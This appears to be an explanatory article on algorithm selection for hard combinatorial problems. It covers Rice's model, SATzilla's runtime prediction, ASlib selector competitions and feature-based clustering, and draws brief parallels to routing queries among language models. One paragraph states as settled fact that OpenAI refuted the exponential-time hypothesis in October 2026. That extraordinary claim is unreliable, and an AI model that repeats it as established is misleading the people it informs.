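# Dividing a problem class and choosing a specialist for each input: algorithm selection and its lessons for AI models

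## Choosing a solver for each problem instance

Algorithm selection is the task of choosing, for each problem instance, the algorithm likely to do best on it. Computer scientists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly in combinatorial optimisation, where there are usually several good programs for the same kind of problem and none is best on every instance. People who build on AI language models now face a similar choice, since no model is both the best and the cheapest for every request.

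### Hard problems and the programs that solve them

Combinatorial optimisation means finding the best object in a finite but usually enormous set. In the standard example, the travelling salesman problem, the goal is to find the shortest tour that visits each city once and returns to the start, given the distances between the cities. Even twenty cities allow about 6 × 10^16 different tours, so a program cannot try them all and has to rule out most of them without checking each one. The travelling salesman problem is a problem class, and a particular set of cities and distances is an instance of it. A solver is a program that takes any instance of the class and returns an answer.

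The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick algorithm for it would yield a quick algorithm for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a quick algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and nobody has proved that none exists. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many instances that arise in practice are manageable.

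Algorithm selection became well known through its use on propositional satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT instance is a logical formula over variables that can be true or false, such as "(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y or z)". The task is to find values that make the whole formula true or to establish that there are none. Setting y and z to true satisfies this example. A formula with 50 variables has about 10^15 possible combinations of values. SAT was the first problem shown to be NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard and itself in NP. Yet *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* describes SAT solvers as primary tools for hard computational problems. Engineers translate their own problem into a formula and run the solver on it.

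In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for a basic form of SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. This changes very little for anyone choosing a solver. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's parameters that the version with the best bound is still an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. The algorithm also doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating an instance of that problem into a formula adds too many variables (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

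Practical solvers therefore depend on heuristics. Kotthoff (2012), in *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems*, describes a heuristic as a strategy for choosing each step of a search, without any guarantee of reaching a solution. For the travelling salesman problem, one heuristic is to always drive to the nearest city not yet visited. A heuristic works well when its underlying assumption fits the instance and can fail badly when it doesn't. *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff, 2018) opens with the example of SAT. Tree-based solvers, designed for structured formulas from industry, fix one variable at a time and backtrack when they hit a contradiction. Local search solvers, designed for randomly generated formulas, start from a complete assignment and keep changing it. Each kind often solves formulas that the other fails to solve.

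Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues (2018) argue convincingly in *Automated Algorithm Selection* that the "no free lunch" theorem of Wolpert and Macready does not explain why different solvers do best on different instances. The theorem implies that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems, but it requires arbitrary search landscapes. The instances of any problem of interest have compact descriptions, so they cannot be arbitrary. *Using Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Algorithm Selection in Constraint Optimisation* (2026) still presents the theorem as the basis of the field. Kotthoff points out that if the theorem did apply, it would also cover the selection method, whose gains on some problems would be cancelled by losses on others. Whether a given set of solvers complement one another has to be measured.

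A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to continue or answer the text it receives. A router is a rule that sends each user query to one of several language models. A scaffold consists of the prompts, tools, control loop and checks that surround a language model and make it carry out a task.

### Rice's model

Rice's *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (1975) first formalized the idea. Purdue University issued it as a technical report, and *Advances in Computers* published it in 1976, the date most later authors give. The model has five parts, which SAT illustrates well.

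The problem space contains every formula that might turn up. (Rice says "problem" for what most later authors call an instance.) A set of measurements turns each formula into a short list of numbers, its features, such as the number of variables and the number of clauses per variable. The feature space contains all such lists, and the algorithm space contains the available solvers. A performance measure gives how well a solver does on a formula, for example its running time in seconds. Rice also allowed several measurements at once, which a further rule combines into one number. The part that somebody has to design is the selection mapping, which takes a formula's features and returns a solver, ideally the one that performs best on that formula.

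Later work uses the same model with small changes. Kerschke and colleagues define the task as building a selector that maps each instance to an algorithm from a given set so that overall performance is optimal. *ASlib* (2015), a benchmark library for the field, adds a probability distribution over instances, and the goal becomes to optimise expected performance on that distribution. The distribution matters because a selector that is excellent on one mix of instances may be poor on another. The fixed set of solvers from which a selector picks is called a portfolio.

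The features let a selector choose a solver for instances it has not seen. For known instances, running every solver on each one is enough to find the best, but the resulting list of winners does not help with a new instance. Kotthoff says the difficulty is turning that list into a rule that performs well on new problems, and cites a proof by Guo that the selection problem in general is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it in every case. Practitioners therefore settle for good rules. Most of them run the candidate solvers on a sample of instances and use machine learning to relate features to performance, as the SATzilla solvers do for SAT.

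Rice listed four criteria for a good selection. The most demanding requires the best algorithm for every problem. The other three relax it by considering only some of the possible mappings, by using one algorithm for a whole subclass of problems, or by doing both. Kotthoff observes that the relaxed versions are more common in practice, since there is rarely enough data about individual problems or algorithms to find the best mapping for everything.

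Rice's criterion for a subclass is to use the single algorithm that loses the least performance compared with choosing the best algorithm for each problem. If the loss is averaged over the subclass, this is the algorithm with the best average performance, because the average for the problem-by-problem choice is the same whichever algorithm it is compared with. If the criterion instead uses the worst loss on any single problem, the answer can differ, because an algorithm with a good average may do very badly on one problem.

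Rice also described features as "a way to systematize the introduction of problem subclasses". A selector uses only an instance's features, so it must choose the same solver for any two instances with identical features. The features therefore divide the problem class into groups that the selector treats alike. A single yes-or-no feature creates two groups, while fifty finely graded measurements may put almost every instance in its own group. Each group is a sub-class, which here means a set of instances within a class that share one treatment when somebody designs or chooses a solver. A solver built or tuned for one sub-class is a specialist. Rice proposed judging features by how much performance varies among the instances they group together.

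### How much there is to gain

In a small example, three solvers, A, B and C, run on 100 instances that fall into three sub-classes, X, Y and Z. Of the 30 instances in Y, 20 suit B and 10 suit A. The entries are average seconds per instance.

| Instances | Number | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Y, those that suit B | 20 | 80 | 5 | 100 |
| Y, those that suit A | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
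| Z | 20 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 43 | 46 | 82 |

The single best solver is the solver in the portfolio with the best average over all instances, here A, at 43 seconds. It is the sensible choice without per-instance selection, so any selector has to beat it. Finding it is a simpler selection problem, which Kerschke and colleagues call per-set selection. This involves testing every solver on a representative set of instances and keeping the best one, and it requires no features. They note that a solver competition does much the same, and that people often take its winner to be the single best solver.

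The best choice per sub-class is a fixed table that assigns each sub-class the solver with the lowest average time on it. Sub-class X gets solver A, which averages 10 seconds. Y gets B, which averages 20 seconds there, compared with 60 for A. Z gets C, which averages 10 seconds. The overall average, weighted by the number of instances in each sub-class, is 13 seconds.

The oracle is a hypothetical selector that always picks the best solver for each instance and takes no time to choose. It differs from the table only on the 10 instances of Y that suit A, and it averages 10 seconds. Many authors call it the virtual best solver. Lindauer and colleagues note that it performs like a machine that runs all the solvers in parallel with no overhead and stops as soon as one finishes.

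With the two ends fixed, one number places any selector between them:

remaining gap = (selector − oracle) / (best single solver − oracle)

A value of 0 means perfect choice, 1 means no improvement on the best single solver, and a value above 1 means the selector does worse than that solver. In the table for X, Y and Z, the remaining gap is (13 − 10) / (43 − 10), or 0.09. The formula also works unchanged for scores where higher is better, such as accuracy, because the numerator and denominator both change sign.

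Published figures can be hard to compare because papers use different measures and baselines. *Unsupervised Multi-kernel Learning for Automated Algorithm Selection* (Lu, Eftimov and Doerr, 2026) reports gap closure, which is 1 minus the remaining gap, so higher values are better. Lindauer and colleagues define the best single solver as the winner on the training instances, while Lu and colleagues use the winner on the test instances. The test-set winner is a slightly harder baseline because nobody could have known it in advance. The ratio is undefined when the best single solver and the oracle perform identically or nearly so, as *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026) points out for individual instances.

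The remaining gap is a fraction of the difference between the best single solver and the oracle, which can be large or trivial. In the 2017 competition that Lindauer and colleagues describe, where lower scores were better, the best single solver's score was 265 times the oracle's on one set of quantified Boolean formulas (a harder relative of SAT), leaving out instances that no solver could finish. On a task of choosing machine-learning methods, the factor was 1.02. A selector with a remaining gap of 0.5 would halve the best single solver's score on the first task and lower it by about 1% on the second. Kerschke and colleagues put the remaining gap of leading selectors for combinatorial problems, as of 2018, between 0.04 and 0.75.

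### Between and within sub-classes

The distance from the best single solver to the oracle splits into two parts, with the best choice per sub-class as the point of division:

best single solver − oracle = (best single solver − best choice per sub-class) + (best choice per sub-class − oracle)

A fixed table can recover the part between sub-classes, but recovering the part within them requires finer distinctions. Neither part can be negative. The best table does at least as well as the best single solver, because a table can assign that solver to every sub-class. The oracle does at least as well as the best table, because it can make the same choices.

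In the example the total is 33 seconds, of which 30 lie between sub-classes and 3 within them. Compared with using A everywhere, the table gains nothing on X, where A already wins. It gains an average of 40 seconds on the 30 instances of Y and 90 seconds on the 20 instances of Z, which contribute 12 and 18 seconds to the overall average. The 3 seconds within sub-classes come from the 10 instances of Y on which B takes 50 seconds and A would take 20. A finer division of Y would move those 3 seconds into the part between sub-classes, so the split depends on how the sub-classes are drawn.

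Two measurements on language models show how much the split between and within task types can vary. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) gave 294 questions of seven types, in three languages, to 14 models twice, and counted an answer only if the model was right both times. The best single model scored 245 and the oracle 274. Using one fixed model per task type scored 266, so choosing by type recovered 21 of the 29 questions that separated the best single model from the oracle. The other 8 required choosing between models within a type. Lee picked the model for each type using the same questions that were used for scoring, which biases the 266 upward.

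The averages from *LLMRouterBench* (2026), which covers 33 models and 21 datasets, show the opposite. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports them as 68.01 for the best single model, 73.10 for the best model per dataset and 91.64 for the oracle. Choosing the best model for each dataset therefore closes only 5.09 points of the 23.63-point gap between the best single model and the oracle, about a fifth. Part of the difference may be luck, because an oracle over many models gets credit for every answer that any of them happens to get right. Lee's data fit that explanation, since the part of the gap within task types was 12 questions instead of 8 when Lee scored the first run alone.

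### Paying for the choice

The averages so far leave out the time needed to compute an instance's features, which *ASlib* counts as part of the selector's performance. Suppose that recognising whether an instance belongs to X, Y or Z takes 3 seconds. The table then averages 16 seconds instead of 13, and its remaining gap rises from 0.09 to 6/33, or 0.18. Suppose also that a more thorough analysis takes 8 seconds and identifies the best solver for every instance. It averages 10 + 8 = 18 seconds and has a remaining gap of 8/33, or 0.24, so it performs worse than the table even though its choices are perfect.

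| Method | Average seconds | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| A on everything | 43 | 1 |
| Best choice per sub-class, free | 13 | 0.09 |
| Best choice per sub-class, 3 s to recognise it | 16 | 0.18 |
| Perfect choice per instance, 8 s to make it | 18 | 0.24 |
| Oracle | 10 | 0 |

Choosing a solver for each sub-class saves time if recognising the sub-class takes less than 30 seconds, the part of the gap that lies between sub-classes. Choosing one for each instance saves more time only if the extra analysis takes less than 3 seconds, the part of the gap within sub-classes. Here the extra analysis takes 5 seconds, so choosing by sub-class is faster.

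These figures also depend on how the performance measure treats failure. Solvers usually run under a time limit, and a common measure, penalised average runtime (PAR10), counts an unfinished run as ten times the limit. Suppose the 100-second entries in the example are runs that hit a 100-second limit. Under PAR10, A's average rises from 43 to 223 seconds because of its 20 failures on Z, while the table and the oracle stay at 13 and 10. With three seconds of recognition added, the remaining gap is only 0.03. A selector can therefore look nearly perfect mainly because it avoids failures, even if it has little skill at telling fast solvers from slightly faster ones.

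Mistakes also vary in their effect. Lindauer and colleagues stress that an error hardly matters on an instance where all solvers perform alike, but matters a great deal where all but one perform poorly. With the original running times, sending one instance of X to B by mistake adds 0.3 seconds to the overall average, whereas sending one instance of Z to A adds 0.9. Three errors of the second kind in 100 instances raise the table's average from 16 seconds to 18.7, which makes it slower than the perfect choice at 18 seconds.

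## How SATzilla predicts which solver to run

SATzilla is a SAT solver built from a portfolio of other SAT solvers. It estimates how long each would take on a given formula, then runs the one with the lowest estimate. A first version took two second places and one third place in the 2003 SAT Competition. *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2008) describes SATzilla07, the heavily revised version that competed in 2007, and its first successors.

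The only way to learn a solver's exact running time on a formula is to run it, so SATzilla replaces the oracle with predictions. Xu and colleagues use empirical hardness models, each fitted to one solver's past runs, to quickly estimate that solver's running time from a formula's features.

### Instances and solvers

Almost all the work happens before SATzilla receives a formula to solve. It begins with a collection of formulas that resemble the ones to come. For 2007 the team gathered 4,811 from earlier competitions, in the contest's three categories: 2,300 random, 1,490 handmade and 1,021 industrial. They discarded the roughly 32% that none of their solvers finished within 1,200 seconds. Of the rest, they used 40% to fit the models, 30% to make design decisions and 30% for the final tests.

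The next step is to choose candidate solvers whose running times have little correlation, because switching between two solvers doesn't help on formulas where both are slow. The team picked seven from past competitions, each the best on some group of formulas. The table gives the share of formulas that each of four of these solvers solved in time, counting only formulas that at least one of the seven solved.

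| Solver | Random | Handmade | Industrial | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March_dl04 | 85% | 80% | 42% | 73% |
| Minisat 2.0 | 62% | 73% | 76% | 69% |
| Eureka | 40% | 59% | 84% | 57% |
| Kcnfs06 | 81% | 33% | 13% | 50% |

Kcnfs06 ranks last of the seven solvers overall, but on random formulas it is nearly as good as March_dl04, the best single solver. All seven can prove that a formula has no solution. The team left local search solvers out of the 2007 selection because they cannot do this, so choosing one for an unsatisfiable formula would waste the entire time limit.

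### What SATzilla measures in a formula

SATzilla07 describes each formula with 48 numbers, called features. Xu and colleagues chose them from 84 that Nudelman and colleagues had proposed in 2004, leaving out those that were slow to compute, unstable or the same for every formula.

| Type | Number | What the features measure |
|---|---|---|
| Problem size | 3 | Number of clauses, number of variables, and their ratio |
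| Variable–clause graph | 10 | How many clauses each variable occurs in, and how many variables each clause contains |
| Variable graph | 4 | How many other variables each variable shares a clause with |
| Balance | 10 | The mix of plain and negated variables, and the share of clauses with two or three entries |
| Closeness to Horn formulas | 6 | The share of Horn clauses, and how often each variable occurs in one |
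| Tree-search probing | 7 | What happens in the first steps of a tree-based search |
| Local-search probing | 8 | How quickly a short local search improves, and where it gets stuck |

For example, in the formula "(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y or z)", the variable x occurs in two clauses, y in three and z in one, so the average number of clauses per variable is 2. SATzilla records this average, along with the minimum, the maximum and two measures of spread.

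A Horn clause contains at most one variable without a "not". Only the second and third clauses qualify, so the share of Horn clauses is two thirds. The share matters because a formula made up entirely of Horn clauses is easy to solve.

SATzilla computes its probing features by running a solver briefly and recording what it does. Suppose a tree-based search sets y to true. The third clause then forces z to be true, a step called unit propagation. SATzilla counts these steps at depths 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 of the search. A high count means each decision settles many variables, which leaves less to search.

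### Pre-solvers and a backup

Some formulas are so easy that solving them takes less time than computing their features. SATzilla therefore first runs pre-solvers on every formula for a few seconds. For random, handmade and mixed formulas, the team chose five seconds of March_dl04 followed by two seconds of SAPS, a local search solver whose running times had a correlation of only 0.118 with March_dl04's. Pre-solving also removes the easy formulas from the training data, so the models are trained on harder ones.

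The team also chose a backup solver for formulas whose features take too long to compute, which happened only with industrial formulas. They picked the solver that did best on those formulas, which was Eureka for the industrial and mixed versions of SATzilla.

### Predicting the running time

SATzilla fits a separate model for each solver to predict the logarithm of its running time. Times on hard problems range from milliseconds to weeks. On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold error counts the same for a one-second run as for a run of many minutes, so a few very long runs cannot dominate the fit.

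The first task is to decide which features to use. Starting from none, the procedure repeatedly adds the feature that most reduces the prediction error on formulas held out of the fitting. It then adds the product of every pair of surviving features, including squares, and selects again. The products let the effect of one feature depend on another, as when a high ratio of clauses to variables matters more in large formulas. Write φ(x) for the final list of quantities for a formula with features x. The prediction is a weighted sum:

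predicted log time = w · φ(x)

Ridge regression supplies the weights:

w = (δI + ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀy

Here Φ is a table with one row φ(x) for each training formula, y is the list of the solver's log running times on those formulas, I is the identity matrix and δ is a small constant, 0.001. These weights minimise the sum of the squared prediction errors plus δ times the sum of the squared weights. Without the δ term this would be ordinary least squares, which can give two features that carry nearly the same information huge weights of opposite sign that cancel on the training data but not on other formulas. The team had tried more complex methods in similar settings and found that the gain in accuracy did not justify the extra computation.

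A complication is that many runs never finished. If a solver was still running after 1,200 seconds, its true time is unknown but certainly higher. Dropping such runs would make the solver look faster than it is, and so would recording them as 1,200 seconds. Xu and colleagues use a method by Schmee and Hahn that estimates the missing times. It first fits a model as if the unfinished runs had ended at the limit. It then replaces each one with the time the model would expect given that the run exceeded the limit, fits again, and repeats until the numbers settle. For a model that predicts a log time μ with typical error σ, and a limit whose logarithm is c, the replacement value is

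μ + σ · f(a) / (1 − F(a)), where a = (c − μ)/σ

and f and F are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. Suppose the model predicts 1,000 seconds with a typical error of 0.5 in base-10 logarithms, which is a factor of about three. Once it is known that the run lasted longer than 1,200 seconds, the expected value rises to about 2,800 seconds. In an earlier comparison by the same team, both simpler treatments gave significantly worse models.

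The second complication is that satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas behave differently. A search can stop as soon as it finds one solution, whereas proving that none exists means ruling out every possibility. Models fitted to only one kind are simpler and more accurate, but nobody knows in advance which kind a new formula is. SATzilla fits both models for every solver and blends them:

predicted log time = p · (w_sat · φ(x)) + (1 − p) · (w_unsat · φ(x))

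To get the weight p, SATzilla first uses a classifier to estimate, from the formula's features, the probability s that the formula is satisfiable. It then computes p = 1 / (1 + e^(−v·[x; s])), where [x; s] is the list of features with s added at the end, and v is a list of numbers chosen to make the blended predictions as accurate as possible on the training data. The weight p can therefore differ from s. For example, if the model for satisfiable formulas also predicts well for a certain type of unsatisfiable formula, p can give that model more weight on formulas of that type.

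For example, if the satisfiable model predicts 10 seconds, the unsatisfiable model predicts 1,000, and p, the predicted probability that the formula is satisfiable, is 0.8, the weighted average of the base-10 logs is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, or about 25 seconds. The classifier correctly labeled 94% of random formulas and 92% of industrial ones, but only 70% of handmade ones.

### Choosing the final portfolio

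Adding a solver to the portfolio can make SATzilla slower overall, which could not happen if it always chose the best solver. Suppose a solver is the best choice on 2 formulas out of 100 and saves 50 seconds on each. Suppose also that SATzilla underestimates the solver's runtime on 3 other formulas and chooses it, which adds 200 seconds each time. Removing the solver would then add 100 seconds and save 600, for a net saving of 500 seconds.

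The last offline step is to test every subset of the seven candidates on the validation formulas and keep the subset that performs best as a portfolio. The version of SATzilla07 for random formulas used three solvers, the industrial version four, and the handmade and mixed versions five each.

When a new formula arrives, SATzilla runs the pre-solvers and stops if one of them succeeds. Otherwise it computes the formula's features, or runs the backup solver if it can't compute them. Once it has the features, it predicts how long each solver in the portfolio would take and runs the one with the shortest predicted time. If that solver crashes, SATzilla runs the next best.

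### SATzilla in the 2007 competition

SATzilla07 won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze in a field of more than 30 solvers. Two of the golds were in the separate random and handmade categories that each combined satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, and the third was for unsatisfiable handmade formulas. The silver was for satisfiable handmade formulas and the bronze for unsatisfiable random ones. Local search solvers won all the medals for satisfiable random formulas.

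Xu and colleagues also compared each version of SATzilla with the best of its component solvers on their test formulas. SATzilla's times include pre-solving and feature computation.

| Formulas | Best component solver | SATzilla07's average time | Formulas solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | March_dl04 | over three times faster | 20% more |
| Handmade | March_dl04 | about 45% less | 13% more |
| Industrial | Eureka | over 23% faster | 9% more |
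| All three | March_dl04 | 159 s against 389 s | 20% more |

The medals are better evidence than this table because copies of the same formula could appear in both the training and test sets. The team kept repeated entries for formulas that had appeared in several competitions and split one pool of formulas at random into the two sets.

The team missed the deadline for an industrial entry and simulated the contest afterwards. Their solver solved 87% of the formulas, more than any of that category's medallists, but it scored lower than Minisat07, which solved 72%. The scoring rules divided a fixed number of points for each formula among the solvers that solved it, so a solver earned more for a formula that few others could solve.

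For the successor, SATzilla07+, the team fitted models that predict a solver's score instead of its running time. Unfinished runs score exactly zero, so the team no longer had to estimate how long they would have taken. A local search solver also scores zero on an unsatisfiable formula, so the team could add local search solvers to the portfolio. On random formulas, the average time fell from 218 to 84 seconds, and the share solved rose from 86.5% to 97.8%. On industrial formulas, the new version scored 11.5% higher than the best single solver. A further version with six models per solver, one for each combination of category and satisfiability, did best on the mixed set.

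### Choosing without predicting times

A selector only needs to rank the solvers correctly. If two solvers take 100 and 200 seconds, predictions of 10 and 20 seconds lead to the right choice, while the much more accurate predictions of 160 and 150 lead to the wrong one. Later versions of SATzilla predict the ranking directly. According to Lindauer and colleagues, these versions train a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, for each pair of solvers to predict which will do better. SATzilla then picks the solver that wins the most comparisons. With 31 solvers, that takes 465 forests.

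These forests are cost-sensitive, meaning that a training formula counts for more if choosing the wrong solver for it hurts performance more. SATzilla later won several first places in the 2009 SAT Competition and the 2012 SAT Challenge.

Nikolić, Marić and Janičić (2011), in *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT*, dispensed with fitted models altogether. Their selector finds the nine training formulas most similar to the new one. For each solver it adds up the running times on those nine, penalising unfinished runs as PAR10 does, and it runs the solver with the lowest total. The core of the program is about 100 lines of code. It uses 29 of SATzilla's features, all of which come from reading the formula without running a solver on it. The distance between formulas x and y is

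d(x, y) = Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ| / (√(xᵢyᵢ) + 1)

where the sum runs over the features. The denominator makes a difference count for less between large numbers. The values 100 and 110 are about 0.09 apart, while 1 and 11 are about 2.3 apart. This measure beat ordinary straight-line distance on the training data for every number of neighbours from 1 to 30.

The test used all 1,143 formulas of the 2009 SAT Competition. Both selectors drew on the same 13 solvers, and SATzilla had the advantage of a version specialised for each category. The table gives the number of formulas solved.

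| | All formulas | Not in the training set | Industrial, not in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single solver | 355 | 243 | 82 |
| SATzilla 2009 | 635 | 513 | 70 |
| Nine nearest neighbours | 692 | 553 | 80 |
| Oracle | 816 | 659 | 90 |

On all formulas, the remaining gap is 0.39 for SATzilla and 0.27 for the nearest-neighbour method. Nikolić and colleagues think the simpler method does better because it relies on a few closely related formulas, while SATzilla's models average over thousands. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate that cause, since the two systems also differ in their features and pre-solvers.

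The last column covers industrial formulas that had not appeared before. The best single solver beat every selector on them, and the remaining gap was 1.25 for nearest neighbours and 2.5 for SATzilla. Nikolić and colleagues suspect that these formulas differed from the training set.

### A common benchmark and two competitions

People who write solvers resented the success of selectors in competitions, because a portfolio could win with their work and draw attention away from new designs. From 2013 the SAT Competition excluded entries that combined more than two solvers, though by 2018 it had admitted them again in a special track. Selection could still have improved results. According to *ASlib*, the best of 35 solvers in one track of the 2014 competition solved 77% of the formulas, and a selector that always chose the best solver for each formula would have solved 92%.

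*ASlib* is a library for testing selectors separately from solvers. Each scenario records how every solver performed on every instance, along with the instance features and a fixed division into training and test sets. Researchers can evaluate a selector by looking up results instead of running solvers for weeks, and everyone gets the same numbers. Release 2.0 has 17 scenarios from six fields, each with 2 to 31 solvers and 296 to 4,642 instances. Most of the scenarios come from publications that reported gains from selection, so the library cannot show how often selection helps on an arbitrary problem.

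Lindauer and colleagues organised two competitions with this format. In 2015, eight selectors competed on 13 scenarios, and zilla, the newest version of SATzilla, won with an average remaining gap of 0.37. It nearly always came first or second on SAT scenarios, with an average rank of 1.4, but its average rank on the other scenarios was 6.5 out of 8. None of the differences between the eight entries was statistically significant. Two basic, untuned selectors that the organisers ran for comparison reached 0.40 and 0.43.

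The 2017 competition had 11 scenarios, eight of them new, and the winner, ASAP.v2, had an average remaining gap of 0.38. The field had made little progress in two years, although the 2017 scenarios were more varied. The results differed much more between scenarios than between the leading selectors:

| Scenario | Median remaining gap | Best remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random SAT, 2011 solvers | 0.08 | 0.04 |
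| Mixed SAT, 2012 solvers (2015 contest) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Mixed SAT, 2012 solvers (2017 contest) | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Industrial SAT, 2003–2016 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Random SAT, 2012 solvers | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Choosing a machine-learning method | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Constraint solving, by solution quality | 1.59 | 0.02 |

In the last three scenarios, at least half of the selectors did no better than the best single solver. Two of the 2017 entries did worse than the best single solver on average over all scenarios, with remaining gaps of 2.10 and 2.51. On a weighted form of MaxSAT, where the aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible, each had a gap of about 8.

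Some of these figures reflect luck more than skill. In the 2012 random SAT scenario, most of the best solvers make random choices and the data include only one run of each, so the oracle's score is partly luck. Lindauer and colleagues advise against using the scenario. Luck also helped ASAP.v2 to its near-perfect 0.02 on constraint solving. When the organisers repeated its run with 1,500 different random seeds, fewer than 1 in 200 did as well. With its median result there, it would have finished third.

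### Solver selection in 2025 and 2026

Recent selectors still have SATzilla's structure, and most new work concerns the features. *GraphBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for machine learning on graphs, reports that state-of-the-art SAT selectors still use hand-made features, mostly with models designed for tables of numbers. A graph neural network instead learns its own features from a graph of the formula.

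*Using Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Algorithm Selection in Constraint Optimisation* describes a method that turns each instance into a graph of variables, operations and constraints, and labels every node by its type. Each node then gets a new label that combines its own with those of its neighbours, and the counts of the labels are the features. The tests used 289 instances from the 2023 to 2025 MiniZinc Challenges, a contest for constraint solvers, and the task was to choose among three solvers. Excluding the time to compute the features, the remaining gap was 0.52 with the new features and 0.55 with an established hand-made set. The small difference suggests that better descriptions of the instance will not close the gap by themselves.

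A selector built on a graph neural network does better on the travelling salesman problem. *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* tested it with time limits of 10 and 60 seconds. When measured by tour length, the remaining gap was 0.27 with one limit and 0.34 with the other. When measured by each solver's rank, the gap with the 60-second limit was 0.52, so the same selector can look good or mediocre depending on the measure.

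No selection method is clearly best. *LLM-Guided Graph Generation for Structure-Based Local Improvement Methods* (2026) compared five ways of choosing the settings of a procedure that improves solutions piece by piece. The best fixed setting won in about 18 to 22% of cases and every selector won in more than 31%, but the best selector changed with the random seed.

Reported scores can also overstate the performance of a selector that works in two stages, first choosing a family of solvers and then a solver within it. Researchers often score the first stage as if the second were perfect. Zhang, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *Partition Scores Are Not System Scores*, measured the effect on five public benchmarks, two of them from ASlib. On one that combines constraint and SAT solvers, the two-stage selector's advantage over a simpler method shrank from 33 points to 20 once a real selector made the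 second choice. In 4 of 10 comparisons, the two-stage selector lost its advantage and the simpler method scored higher, in some cases by a small margin.

In some fields, choosing an algorithm for each instance gains little. *Context-Aware Synthesis of Optimization Pipelines for Warehouse Optimization* (2026) found that for most objectives based on distance, a single strategy was nearly as good as the best choice for each instance. The exception was the Foodmart set, where local search did best on small and medium instances but ran out of time on the larger ones. Simpler construction methods were more reliable on those larger instances.

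## Ways to divide a problem class into sub-classes

SATzilla relies on formulas with similar features suiting the same solvers. Rice's paper includes a test of whether features have this property. Take two instances with identical feature values and compare how well one algorithm does on each. If the features are good, the difference is small for every such pair and every algorithm. For a group G of instances that share the same feature values, the largest difference is

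spread(G) = max |p(A, x) − p(A, y)|

where p(A, x) is the performance of algorithm A on instance x, and the maximum runs over all algorithms in the portfolio and all pairs x, y in G. Among feature sets of a given size, the best is the one whose worst group has the smallest spread.

A group can look natural and still fail this test. The formulas in the SAT Competition's random category all have randomly generated clauses and look much alike, but some have a solution and others don't. Xu and colleagues note that only local search solvers finish in reasonable time on certain hard satisfiable random formulas, but these solvers always run until the time limit on an unsatisfiable formula. A local search solver may therefore take two seconds on one formula in this category and the full 1,200 on another. Of the random test formulas that at least one solver could solve, the best local search solver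 solved 67.4%, the best tree-based solver 78.4%, and SATzilla07+ 97.8%.

Rice's test is stricter than necessary for choosing a solver. Suppose solver A takes 1 second on the small instances of a group and 500 on the large ones, and solver B always takes twice as long. The spread is 998 seconds (B's 1,000 minus its 2), yet A is the right choice for the whole group. One solver is a good choice for a group if it is best, or nearly best, on every instance.

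### Labels known in advance

The simplest way to form sub-classes is to use existing labels, such as competition categories or the source of an instance. These labels can guide the design of specialists even if new instances arrive without them.

In *Hydra-MIP*, Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) tried this on mixed integer programming, where the task is to optimise a linear formula under linear constraints with some variables restricted to whole numbers. They varied 74 parameters of CPLEX, a commercial solver. A configuration is one complete choice of parameter values. They mixed instances from known sources, such as planning a corridor of land for grizzly bears and deciding who wins an auction. They gathered one configuration for each source, added the CPLEX default, and trained a selector to choose among them from the features of each instance. They compared this with Hydra, which adds configurations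 to a portfolio one round at a time and does not use the source labels. The table gives the average time in seconds on test instances.

| Mixture | CPLEX default | One configuration for the whole mixture | One configuration per source, with selector | Hydra, no source labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife corridors and auctions | 424 | 134 | 39 | 48 |
| The same plus woodpecker conservation | 406 | 151 | 99 | 112 |
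| Five sources | 156 | 126 | 48 | 62 |

Using the labels produced very good specialists with little effort, but the labels weren't essential. Hydra came within 14 seconds of the labelled portfolio on every mixture. Another variant of Hydra took 95 seconds on the second mixture, slightly less than the labelled portfolio.

### Clustering by features

Without labels, a program can group instances whose features are similar. *ISAC* (instance-specific algorithm configuration; Kadioglu, Malitsky and colleagues, 2010) does this for solvers with many parameters. It divides the training instances into clusters and tunes the solver once for each cluster. SATzilla's approach doesn't carry over to such solvers, because it needs one model per candidate and the CPLEX parameters alone allow about 10^45 configurations.

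It first rescales every feature so that the smallest training value becomes −1 and the largest becomes 1. If the ratio of clauses to variables runs from 2 to 6, a ratio of 5 becomes 0.5. Without this step, features with large values would dominate the distances between instances.

The clustering algorithm, g-means, finds the number of clusters by itself. It starts with all instances in one cluster and repeats the following steps:

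1. Split a cluster provisionally in two, with centres C₁ and C₂.
2. Project every instance x in the cluster onto the line through the two centres, which gives a single number y = (v · x) / (v · v), where v = C₁ − C₂.
3. Check with a statistical test, the Anderson–Darling test, whether these numbers follow a bell curve.
4. If they don't, keep the split. If they do, leave the cluster whole.

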